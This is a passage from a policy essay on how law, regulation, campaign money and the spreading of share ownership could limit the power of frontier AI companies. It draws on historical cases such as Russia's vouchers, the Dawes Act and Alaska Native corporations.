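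States have also made it harder for ordinary shareholders to challenge the people in charge. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), published by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, describes a "race to the bottom" in corporate law. In 2025 Delaware made it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny of deals in which they have a personal interest, after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies elsewhere. Zuckerberg has over 60% of the votes at Meta. Texas now lets companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock, or $30 billion worth in a $1 trillion company, before they can sue on the company's behalf.

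These changes matter less to the clerk than to investors, because shareholder suits mainly recover money for shareholders. In the case Renta cites, investors accused Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, of making the company overpay for a business he partly owned. The suit took more than five years, and Ellison won. Such suits can still expose an executive's misconduct, but a company that profits from helping a president spy on his opponents may not have harmed its shareholders.

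### What does the law require?

Governments can impose duties on a company whatever its shareholders want. These are the main ones that apply to frontier developers in the United States and the European Union, along with a voluntary accord:

| Limit | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty | Power or safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US competition law | Don't gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals; don't make mergers that substantially reduce competition | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, states, injured businesses and customers | Court orders, up to a break-up; triple damages in private suits | Power over a market |
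| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; if it poses systemic risk, test it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly safety |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Safety |
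| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Safety |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a monitoring team, an external auditor and board review | Nobody with legal power to compel | None | Safety |

Competition law is the only one of the five aimed at power, and it deals only with market power. A company may lawfully hold a monopoly that it won by making the best product, but prosecutors can act if they show that it did something like tie up the supply of chips or force customers to buy two products together. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* considers both tactics and proposes stronger remedies, including limits on supplier deals and, as a last resort, a nationalised supply of computing power. Even successful enforcement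 might leave four companies where there would have been one, and all four could sell the same surveillance system to a president.

Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry alone for now. They particularly oppose treating AI companies as utilities, whose prices and quality the government controls, because even experts can't predict which line of research will succeed. Their worry about innovation is reasonable, but utility regulation would do little for non-owners anyway, since a low price doesn't give them any say in what the company does.

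The EU AI Act has the strongest penalties of the safety laws. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and a company with $30 billion in annual turnover could be fined $900 million. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so the Commission could in principle examine a model's effects on elections. However, Tech Policy Press' *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* argues that the Act pays little regard to the scale and power of the companies it regulates. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add that regulators tend to step in when a system is about to reach users, after its developer has decided who controls it and how it works.

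The American state laws are narrower. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through specific dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's control. An AI system that helped a president stop payments to two cities would not meet that definition, no matter how many people couldn't pay their rent as a result. The fines are also small. A company that earns $30 billion a year takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in about 18 minutes.

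Publicity may therefore deter a developer more than the fine. California also forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger, and those employees can sue. Their reports could reveal things that a published framework leaves out. But the law protects staff whose job is to assess such risks, so a programmer outside that team who learned that the chief executive had built a hidden loyalty into a model might not qualify.

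### A promise to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord on what he calls "super intelligence". A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), lists controls for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that gain unintended access to technical systems. Trump called the approach self-policing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding.

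Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

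An outside auditor could be useful to non-owners if the audit were broad enough. The accord mainly covers models that act without being asked, but someone who wanted to concentrate power would be more interested in a model that followed his instructions. Auditors could also test for hidden loyalties and check whether executives can use powerful models without leaving a record. As things stand, a company could pass its audit while its chief executive used an unreleased model to plan a political campaign.

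### Money for elections

AI companies and their owners can also try to influence who writes these laws. In the 2026 elections, a person could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election, and a company could give nothing directly. But both could give unlimited amounts to political groups that campaign independently of candidates.

Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It favours light national regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

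A campaign like the one against Bores can discourage legislators elsewhere whether or not it defeats him. It is also cheap for the donors' industry, since $125 million is a quarter of 1% of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. The companies' disagreements help voters, who hear from both sides. But both groups are arguing about how to regulate AI, and neither has much reason to campaign for taking control away from the companies that fund it. Musk and Zuckerberg's success in Delaware also suggests that a threat to leave can work without any campaign spending.

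### Restraining companies without arming the president

Stronger laws require more powerful enforcers, who may use that power for other purposes. Suppose that no company can release a frontier model until a federal agency declares it safe. If a model would bring in $1 billion a month, a three-month delay would cost its developer $3 billion. An official who wants help with surveillance, or chatbot answers more favourable to the president, would hardly need to threaten the company explicitly. The company may offer the favour unprompted and describe it as cooperation. Hoffman and colleagues highlight the political risk from the Trump administration described in Anthropic's filing, so the company evidently expects investors to care about its relations with the White House.

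A voluntary accord also carries this danger, even without penalties, because it has no statutory definition of compliance and no right of appeal. Officials could praise one company's half-finished controls and criticise a rival's, and the president could still reward or punish either company through government contracts. A narrow law would give him less discretion. It could list the tests a model must pass, require written reasons for any delay, and allow the model's release after 60 days unless a judge agreed to a longer delay. In the example, that would limit the cost of an unjustified delay to about $2 billion. But a dangerous model might reach the public because an overworked agency missed its deadline.

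Splitting enforcement among several bodies also reduces this risk. The attorneys general of California and New York win their own elections and don't answer to the president, although a federal law could override the statutes they enforce. The European Commission doesn't answer to the president either. Private plaintiffs can bring competition cases that the Justice Department would rather drop. Having several enforcers duplicates work, and an ambitious state attorney general may bring a weak case for publicity. For the clerk, having enforcers that no single politician can call off seems worth a few weak cases against rich companies.

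### Who should be able to use the strongest models?

Wide access to AI would reduce the companies' power without handing it to the state. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects that restricting access for safety lets a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a well-funded research commons rather than unconditional openness. Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money would achieve much in an industry that already has so much private investment. But they also argue that imitation is cheap, and if it costs far less to be six months behind, a public laboratory could provide a strong alternative without leading the field.

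The main objection to releasing open-weight models is misuse. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A company can cut off a customer who uses its service for such attacks, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

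Open models also equalise power only partly, because running them takes computing power. An association with 200,000 members and $2 million a year could download the same open model as OpenAI. If an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, costs $3 an hour to rent, that budget would keep 76 of them running all year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The association could usefully check a budget or prepare a lawsuit, but it couldn't match a company that ran a million agents against it.

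Most of what non-owners need from AI is not very dangerous. A clerk whose benefits have stopped might want a model that can find out why, and her association might want one that can audit the software that pays those benefits. Neither needs a model that can break into browsers. It therefore makes sense to hold back the most dangerous capabilities until defenders have had time to prepare, while giving courts, legislators, auditors and journalists early access to the rest. The current lag in cyber capabilities gives defenders about half a year.

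Someone would still have to decide who counts as a journalist or an auditor, and a company or government could use that decision to exclude its critics or opponents. A statute could instead grant access by position, for example to every court and every party in the legislature, and let anyone else who is denied access appeal to a judge.

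## What would a share in the ownership of capital give people who now own little?

Even if a law guaranteed the payroll clerk access to a strong AI model, she would still own none of the company that makes it. Several American politicians and AI companies now want to make people like her part-owners. Ownership can bring income, through dividends, and control, through votes on who runs a company and what it does. Some owners get income without control, like the dentist with index funds, who has no say over AI models.

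### More income, few votes

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of capital. The poorer half of the population earns 30% of the wages and owns 2% of the capital, so its income is:

30% × 60 + 2% × 40 = 18 + 0.8 = 18.8

AI then triples output to 300, and the labour share falls to 10%. Wages now total 30 and capital earns 270, so the poorer half receives:

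30% × 30 + 2% × 270 = 9 + 5.4 = 14.4

It has lost almost a quarter of its income in a country three times as rich. The government responds by taking 20% of every owner's capital and dividing it equally among the whole population. The poorer half gets half of this, or 10% of all capital. It also keeps four-fifths of its original 2%, so it now owns 11.6%:

30% × 30 + 11.6% × 270 = 9 + 31.3 = 40.3

That is more than twice what the poorer half had before AI. But the richer half still owns 88.4% of the capital, enough to win every vote at a company whose ownership follows the national pattern.

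More generally, if the government divides a fraction *x* of all capital equally, the poorer half ends up with 2% + 0.48*x*. The amount it needs to divide depends heavily on the goal:

| Goal for the poorer half | Capital the government must divide equally |
|---|---|
| The same income as before AI (18.8) | 3.4% |
| The same share of national income as before AI (18.8%) | 32.4% |
| A third of the shares | 65.3% |
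| Half of the shares | 100% |

A modest transfer can therefore prevent poverty, while even a drastic one gives the poorer half no majority.

A tax could raise incomes just as much. A 20% tax on capital income would collect 54, and the poorer half would receive 27 of it and pay 1.1. Its income would be 9 + 5.4 + 27 − 1.1, or 40.3 again. If the point of handing out shares is money, the government might as well send cash. The case for shares has to be that they make the money harder to take away, or that they give people some control. (Both calculations assume that owners don't respond by investing less or moving their money abroad.)

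### From charity to an off switch

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing wealth by how much control they give people over capital, in an economy where AI and robots can do all human work. Charity gives the least. *Universal basic income* pays everyone cash out of taxes. A *sovereign wealth fund* holds assets that a state owns and manages, and can pay citizens a dividend. *Universal basic capital* gives every person income-producing assets of their own. Adding a device that lets people switch off their own machines gives them the most control.

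| Scheme | Who pays | Who votes the shares | Who can stop the payments | If the company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Owners who choose to give | The owners | Any donor | The donor decides whether to go on giving |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | The owners | The government | The government may lose the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Companies or taxpayers provide the shares, which then pay dividends | Officials who run the fund | The government, or a company that cuts its dividend | The fund keeps its shares |
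| Universal basic capital | Companies or taxpayers provide the shares, which then pay dividends | Each citizen, or a fund manager on her behalf | A company that cuts its dividend, or a government that seizes or freezes accounts | Citizens keep their shares |
| Basic capital with off switches | Companies or taxpayers provide the machines and shares | Each citizen, who can also stop her own machines | The same people, but they risk a shutdown | Citizens keep their shares, but new machines abroad may have no switch |

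Under a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund, the president who wants to stop payments to two cities only needs to have the treasury's software skip them. If the residents own shares, he has to interfere with private property, which courts have long experience of protecting. But if every account is in one government database, he can freeze a million of them with one instruction, so it would be safer for several independent banks to hold the accounts.

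Shares also offer some protection if a company moves abroad. Trammell and Ho point out that shareholders keep their votes and dividends wherever a company goes, while a government's power to tax and regulate is mostly limited to business done on its territory. But the new host country could tax the dividends heavily, restrict foreigners' votes or seize the company, and an American court could do little about this.

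Trammell and Ho accept that control may not always rise along the scale. A large public fund that answers to voters and uses its shares aggressively might have more influence over companies than 300 million people with a few shares each would. They also think the fear that basic income will collapse may be too fatalistic. When a rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the other taxpayers in effect act against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. This arrangement could last after people stop working. Charity could also last in principle, if robot owners refused to cooperate with anyone who gave nothing, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

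Off switches are meant to replace the strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish, and that devices able to destroy critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. Citizens using the switches would also face the same coordination problem as strikers. Suppose 10,000 citizens each own one machine in a data centre, and the company normally leaves 1,000 machines idle. If 500 people switch theirs off in protest, the company moves the work to idle machines, and the protesters lose income without hurting the company. The protest would work only if more than 1,000 people switched off their machines together.

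### Why not let people buy their own shares?

People who receive a basic income could use it to buy shares, or a small farm, if they wanted more security than the payments offer. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the government to hand out capital instead. People used to living on wages may save too little. A large investor may get better terms than millions of small ones. And wide ownership may protect people other than the owner, much as the American founders thought widespread gun ownership protected gun owners' neighbours.

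Protecting other people seems to me the strongest of these reasons, because people would buy too little of that protection on their own. If the clerk spends $500 on shares, she gives up $500 of groceries, and her purchase doesn't noticeably change how concentrated ownership is. A hundred million such purchases might change it, but each buyer would rather the others made them.

The value of a share also depends on when people receive it. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that full automation would freeze the distribution of wealth. Nobody could get ahead by working or starting a business, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Someone who owned 0.001% of the country's capital at the start would own 0.001% a century later, and someone who owned nothing could get capital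 only through transfers. The essay gives reasons to doubt this outcome, including that voters might tax wealth much more heavily once the economy no longer needed capitalists. But if the argument is even roughly right, shares that people receive before automation are worth much more to them than a promise of shares afterwards.

### A property-owning democracy

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade worried that automation might one day send almost all of a country's output to a few owners of property. A welfare state could tax the owners and pay everyone else, but Meade thought very high income taxes would discourage work and enterprise. They would also leave property in the same hands. Property gives its owner security and bargaining strength as well as income. Meade therefore wanted a *property-owning democracy*, in which most people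 own a substantial amount of capital. He favoured taxes that would break up large inheritances, along with some public ownership that would pay all citizens a dividend.

The American philosopher John Rawls borrowed Meade's term "property-owning democracy" and made the argument more political. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he objected that a capitalist welfare state can guarantee everyone a decent minimum while a small class owns nearly all the productive assets, which lets that class dominate the economy and, through it, politics. A property-owning democracy would spread capital and skills widely from the outset, so that citizens could deal with one another as equals without waiting for the government to supplement their incomes.

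Rawls's version depends on skills as much as on shares, which is a serious problem if AI makes most skills nearly worthless. A nurse without savings is still in a fairly strong position if hospitals need nurses. If they don't, all of her independence has to come from owning capital, and she would need far more capital than Rawls had in mind.

A defender of the welfare state could also object that Rawls's remedy is indirect, since the government could reduce rich people's influence on politics by limiting campaign spending, without changing who owns capital. But no such limit would have stopped owners from threatening to move their companies, as Musk and Zuckerberg did in Delaware.

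A harder objection to answer is that property-owning democracy needs the political equality it is supposed to create. Wealth becomes concentrated again over time, so the state has to keep taxing inheritances and large holdings, and rich people have as much reason to fight those taxes as any others. Non-owners would need to win a single large transfer of shares only once, perhaps while employers still need them, and reversing it would mean taking something away from every voter. Even so, the essay series The Intelligence Curse warns that people should worry about the long-run stability of any arrangement that leaves them without power, even one that makes them rich. It proposes developing technology that keeps people economically useful, as well as sharing the proceeds.

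### Who votes small owners' shares?

Most small investors own shares through funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, and the fund's manager usually casts the votes that come with them. A few firms, notably BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, manage most of the money in American index funds. If 100 million people received equal holdings in such funds, they would all receive dividends, but a handful of managers would decide how to vote the shares.

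These managers have little reason to find out what the owners want. A fund that charges 0.1% a year earns $1 on a $1,000 account, which doesn't pay for much thought about whether a company should sell surveillance software to a president. The manager may also want to run that company's pension plan. Some managers now let investors choose among several voting policies, but each policy covers thousands of decisions, and many people will probably never choose one.

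Direct ownership would let people cast the votes themselves, but many small shareholders don't vote. This is quite rational, because a holding as small as the clerk's will almost never decide the outcome. In the worked example, if the poorer half voted only three in ten of their shares and everyone else voted all of theirs, the poorer half's 11.6% of the shares would account for less than 4% of the votes cast.

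A narrow veto might help small owners more than many additional ordinary shares would. Trammell and Ho mention the possibility of letting minority shareholders block certain changes to company policy. For example, a company might need the consent of a majority of citizen-shareholders before moving abroad or creating shares with extra votes. One elected trustee could cast all the citizens' votes on other matters, which would solve the problem of low turnout. But people would then have more reason to bribe or threaten the trustee, so citizens would need an easy way to remove her.

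### Would so many owners unite against everyone else?

Wide ownership might protect the people who still own little by making owners too numerous and varied to act together against them. If 80 people out of 100 are owners, rather than 10, they will include tenants, nurses and relatives of the people a plot would harm, and somebody will object or leak it. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that if there are enough powerful organisations, plotters may never assemble the majority they need to overthrow a government, just as they can't today.

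Owners who can't vote their shares don't make it harder to abuse a company's power. Even 100 million shareholders make no difference if the founder has most of the votes, or if four fund managers could outvote everyone else. A large number of people with independent votes would make abuse harder, but most schemes for sharing capital don't guarantee that.

The worked example suggests that any common interest owners have in low taxes on capital is weaker than it looks. Suppose that, after the government has divided up 20% of capital, it adds a 10% tax on capital income and shares the proceeds equally among everyone. The tax raises 27. The poorer half pays 3.1 and gets 13.5 back. Everyone who owns less than the average amount of capital comes out ahead, including most of the new owners.

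Small owners may not see it that way. Advertisements against the tax would show a pensioner losing $40 of dividends and leave out the $170 she gets back. Small owners would also have a real reason to oppose taxes that help only outsiders, such as people who have sold their shares or immigrants who arrived after the distribution. If the whole 27 went to newcomers, the poorer half would lose 3.1 and get nothing. Admitting newcomers to the scheme automatically would avoid creating a new class of non-owners opposed by most of the country.

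### Accounts for American children

The United States began a small version of universal basic capital in 2026. A 2025 tax and spending law created "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children under 18. Citizens born from 2025 to 2028 can receive $1,000 from the federal government. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Accounts Offer Eligible Children $1,000*, the accounts hold low-cost index funds with fees of at most 0.1%, and the money can't be withdrawn until the child turns 18. If $1,000 grows by 7% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $3,400 by then. At a yield of 4%, that would pay an 18-year-old about $135 a year.

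The accounts give nothing to adults such as the payroll clerk, but on paper they reach many children. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, reports a White House count of nearly 70 million accounts, more than 60 million of them opened automatically. CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* explains that parents have to claim an account before they can manage it. In November 2026, the accounts held just over $9 billion in total, or around $130 per child. Michael and Susan Dell have pledged $6.25 billion, which will give $250 each to 25 million children aged 10 and under who live outside the richest areas and were born too early for the federal $1,000.

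In September 2026 temporary regulations opened the accounts to gifts of company stock, and in November SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, announced the largest gift so far. It said it would put one new share in every active account, and Elon Musk promised to add a second from his own holdings in June 2027. At that day's share price, the two shares were worth $255, or nearly $18 billion for all 70 million children. Musk has said he will give another share every year.

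Musk argues that people should own stakes in the future economy directly, and these gifts give children property that he can't take back. But the children will have almost no influence on SpaceX, because their shares carry one vote each, while another class carries ten. By Lin's figures, SpaceX's new shares reduce existing owners' stakes by about 0.5% but their votes by only about 0.1%, and Musk keeps roughly 82% of the votes. If every account qualified, the children would together own about 1% of the company and have 0.2% of the votes.

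### Public funds that own AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have control as well as income. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public should own part of what AI companies have built because they built their models from humanity's accumulated knowledge, mostly without permission or payment.

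The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that a company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. This would stop Google, for example, from sharing directors between its AI developer and its search engine. The bill also has rules for when to treat a foreign company as American, which should make it harder to escape the tax by moving headquarters.

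A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The main objection is in the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. A president who wanted to use AI against his opponents would have much to gain from controlling half the votes in every leading AI company. The list would help keep out loyalists only if the president's party didn't control both the list and the confirmation vote. It would be safer if state legislatures or citizens chose some of the commissioners.

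Owning the companies could also make the government a worse regulator. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said a government that buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies cannot stay neutral if it owns part of them. A safety rule that cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10% would lose it $700 billion, and every voter's dividend might shrink. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may see a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

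Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving the government 5% of their equity. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion. Paying out 5% of that sum each year would give each American less than $120. They object that the plan would use up the shares. Selling a tenth of them each year might raise $1.4 trillion over a decade, but none would be left. They want a permanent fund that spends only its returns.

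Even Sanders' $1,000 dividend is less than 2% of what a payroll clerk costs her employer. This comparison slightly understates the fund's value to her, because the dividend would grow if AI companies took over much of the economy, which is when she would need it most. But the fund would have to own the companies that succeeded, and one that held only today's leaders could miss a newcomer that replaced them.

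Neither plan is law. Vice President J. D. Vance has said Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has ordered a study of an AI wealth fund, but Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reports that his government has not decided who would pay for it or who would benefit.

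### What the developers offer

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas early and exploratory. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI warned that the gains from AI could concentrate in a few firms like OpenAI. Spreading the fund's money across the whole economy would reduce the risk of backing the wrong developer, but it would also give citizens a smaller voice in each developer.

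Anthropic has gone further, committing 5% of its own shares to a new fund if stockholders approve, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The Standard's *Musk, Anthropic outline dueling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* (2026) values the initial 5% at $75 billion to $100 billion. The fund might give to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, and displaced workers are one possible focus. Anthropic says none of its equity will go to lobbying or political giving.

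On Trammell and Ho's scale, Anthropic's fund is charity, though a very large one. Anthropic will own it outright, so the people it helps will have no votes and no right to the next payment. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* notes that the developers haven't decided who will choose the beneficiaries. Giving a fixed part of the shares to an independent trust that must pay everyone equally would be a much firmer commitment.

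OpenAI's history shows why that matters. It once capped its investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with any further profit going to its non-profit. An investor who put in $10 million could make at most $1 billion, however much of the economy OpenAI came to run. Astral Codex Ten called this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, and expressed dismay when OpenAI announced plans to change it. OpenAI has since replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The public had stood to receive almost everything above the cap, but ordinary people had no right to enforce the deal themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had legal authority over the non-profit's assets, reviewed the restructuring, won some concessions and chose not to oppose it.

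A citizen who owns her shares can't lose them to a change of company policy, but she can sell them. American children with Trump Accounts gain full control of them at 18, and the Office of Rep. Taylor's *Trump Accounts* lists a first home, college fees and a small business among the things they can spend the money on without penalty. Someone with no wage and an overdue rent bill will be tempted to sell, most likely to somebody richer. A permanent ban on sales would keep ownership wide, but it would also stop owners from using their capital in an emergency. Families can't sell donated stock for up to five years, but this only postpones the choice.

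## Have past schemes to spread ownership lasted?

Four past schemes offer some evidence on whether a payroll clerk who received capital would still have it decades later. In the early 1990s, tens of millions of Russians had to decide whether to keep a claim on their country's industry or sell it for cash. Many Native Americans faced a similar choice over land after 1887. Federal law has so far stopped the shareholders of Alaska's Native corporations from selling their shares. Alaska's Permanent Fund pays residents a yearly dividend but gives them no shares to sell.

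| | Russian vouchers, 1992–94 | Dawes Act, 1887 | Alaska Native corporations, 1971 | Alaska Permanent Fund, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people received | A voucher to exchange for shares in state companies | A plot of land that the tribe had held in common | Usually 100 shares in a regional corporation, and often 100 more in a village one | A yearly cash dividend |
| Could they sell it? | Yes, immediately | Not for 25 years, unless officials allowed it | Only if the corporation's shareholders vote to lift the ban | There is nothing to sell |
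| Who controlled it? | Mostly company managers | Each owner alone, under federal supervision | Native shareholders, who elect the directors | A state corporation invests the fund; the legislature and governor set the dividend |
| What happened? | By the late 1990s a few businessmen controlled many of the largest companies | By 1934 nearly two-thirds of Native land had gone | Native people still own the corporations | The fund grew, but the dividend fell far below its legal formula |

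### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, every Russian citizen, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Its owner could exchange it for shares at an auction, put it into an investment fund or sell it. The share price at an auction depended on how many vouchers people bid. If they bid 10,000 vouchers for 30,000 shares in a factory, each voucher bought three shares. If they bid only 1,000, each bought thirty. A manager who wanted to own his factory therefore had a reason to keep outsiders away from the auction.

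Russia's privatisation programme moved fast. *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) reported that by September 1993 privatised companies employed over 20% of the country's industrial workers. According to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*, more than 40 million Russians came to hold shares in companies or in one of about 600 voucher funds, more shareholders than the United States had.

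Managers started with an advantage. In most companies, employees chose a scheme that let them buy 51% of the voting shares cheaply, and workers who depended on the director for their jobs were unlikely to vote against him. Managers and dealers also bought vouchers from people who needed money after inflation had wiped out most families' savings. *Voucher Privatization Funds* explains that the voucher funds, which might have defended small investors against managers, held small stakes and often couldn't see a company's accounts. They needed allies to change anything, and they had the most success when they worked with the managers.

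Even a family that kept its shares could end up with very little. Suppose a company makes aluminium worth $100 million at a cost of $80 million. Its director sells all of it for $80 million to a trading firm that he owns, and the trading firm resells it for $100 million. The director gets the $20 million profit, and the company has none to share with its shareholders.

The Russian government kept many of the country's most valuable companies until 1995, when it borrowed from commercial banks and offered shares in these companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the banks' owners acquired the shares at very low prices. Norilsk Nickel, a huge Arctic mining company, passed into private ownership this way.

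Russians have argued ever since about what went wrong. At the time, opponents quoted in The Moscow Times said that vouchers had enabled massive fraud and that the state had handed large parts of its companies to criminal groups. Defenders reply that managers were already robbing those companies. In The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), a former adviser recalls that managers had used a 1988 law to move assets into their own private firms. He pressed for vouchers as a counterweight to the managers and wanted privatisation to start before they destroyed the companies. In *Voucher Privatization* (1994), Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny argue that politics largely dictated the design of such programmes, so a better one may not have been available. They had helped to design Russia's programme and describe its purpose as getting politicians out of companies, which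 is a different aim from keeping ownership equal.

Vouchers and weak courts explain different losses. A good court could have stopped the aluminium director, but it wouldn't have stopped a family from selling its vouchers to buy food. A ban on sales would have left that family with its shares, though the director could still have made them worthless. The loans-for-shares deals didn't depend on vouchers, so vouchers are hard to blame for the largest fortunes.

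### Land under the Dawes Act

The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, broke up reservations that tribes had held in common. The government gave individuals plots, usually of 40, 80 or 160 acres, and declared the remaining land "surplus" and offered it for sale, according to the National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus*. If 1,500 people on a hypothetical 500,000-acre reservation each received 100 acres, they would get 150,000 acres in total. The government would offer the other 70% of the reservation for sale before any of them had made a decision about their land.

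Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy. *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page from the US emergency management agency (FEMA), attributes most of the loss to surplus land. *Dawes General Allotment Act*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the 1934 figure at 52 million acres. On either figure, Native Americans lost over 60% of their land, although the government divided up only 118 of the 213 reservations.

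Congress expected speculators to try to acquire the individual plots, so for 25 years the government held them in trust and barred owners from selling without its approval. This protection failed partly because officials could end it early. Project 1492, a history site, explains that a 1906 amendment let the Secretary of the Interior judge an owner "competent" and give her full title, which also made her land taxable. An owner with little cash could then lose the land over an unpaid tax bill, sell it to settle a debt or sign it away to a swindler.

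Owners who kept their plots often couldn't make a living from them. Most of the land was unsuitable for farming, and the government often provided no more than $10 per person a year for equipment, according to *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*. Officials also forced many owners to lease out land they considered idle, usually for little money.

The limits on sale caused another problem when owners died. If each owner of a 160-acre plot leaves their share to four heirs, after four generations the plot has 256 owners with five-eighths of an acre each. None of them can farm such a small share, and 256 people will struggle to agree on a tenant.

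Some supporters of the Dawes Act wanted to protect Native land, while others wanted to speed up its loss, according to the scholarly history excerpted in Perlego's *Dawes Act*. The loss did speed up. A tribe that owned its land in common could refuse a buyer on everyone's behalf, but after the land was divided, the buyer could approach owners one at a time and wait until a bad harvest pushed them to sell.

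### Shares that nobody can sell

In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving over 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations that Alaska Natives would own. A Government of Canada paper describes 12 regional corporations and more than 200 village ones. Any Alaska Native alive at the time could enrol for 100 shares in a regional corporation, and village residents could get 100 more in a village corporation.

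The 1971 law banned sales of the shares for 20 years. Shortly before the ban was due to expire, Congress extended it until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. Directors can call such a vote at most once every five years, according to PolicyRisk's *§1629c Duration of alienability restrictions*. The extension was meant to preserve Native ownership, according to *ANCSA at 35* (2007). A non-Native heir, such as a widower, can inherit shares and receive money from them, but the shares carry no vote until they return to a Native person or a descendant of one, according to the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 92–203* (1971), which reproduces the law as amended.

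The Alaska Native corporations have survived, and some are large. *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* counts 12 regional and 9 village corporations among Alaska's top 49 companies by revenue in 2016. The corporations pay dividends and provide scholarships, jobs and benefits for elders. But many of their shareholders still live in economically depressed villages, so keeping ownership has not been enough to make them rich.

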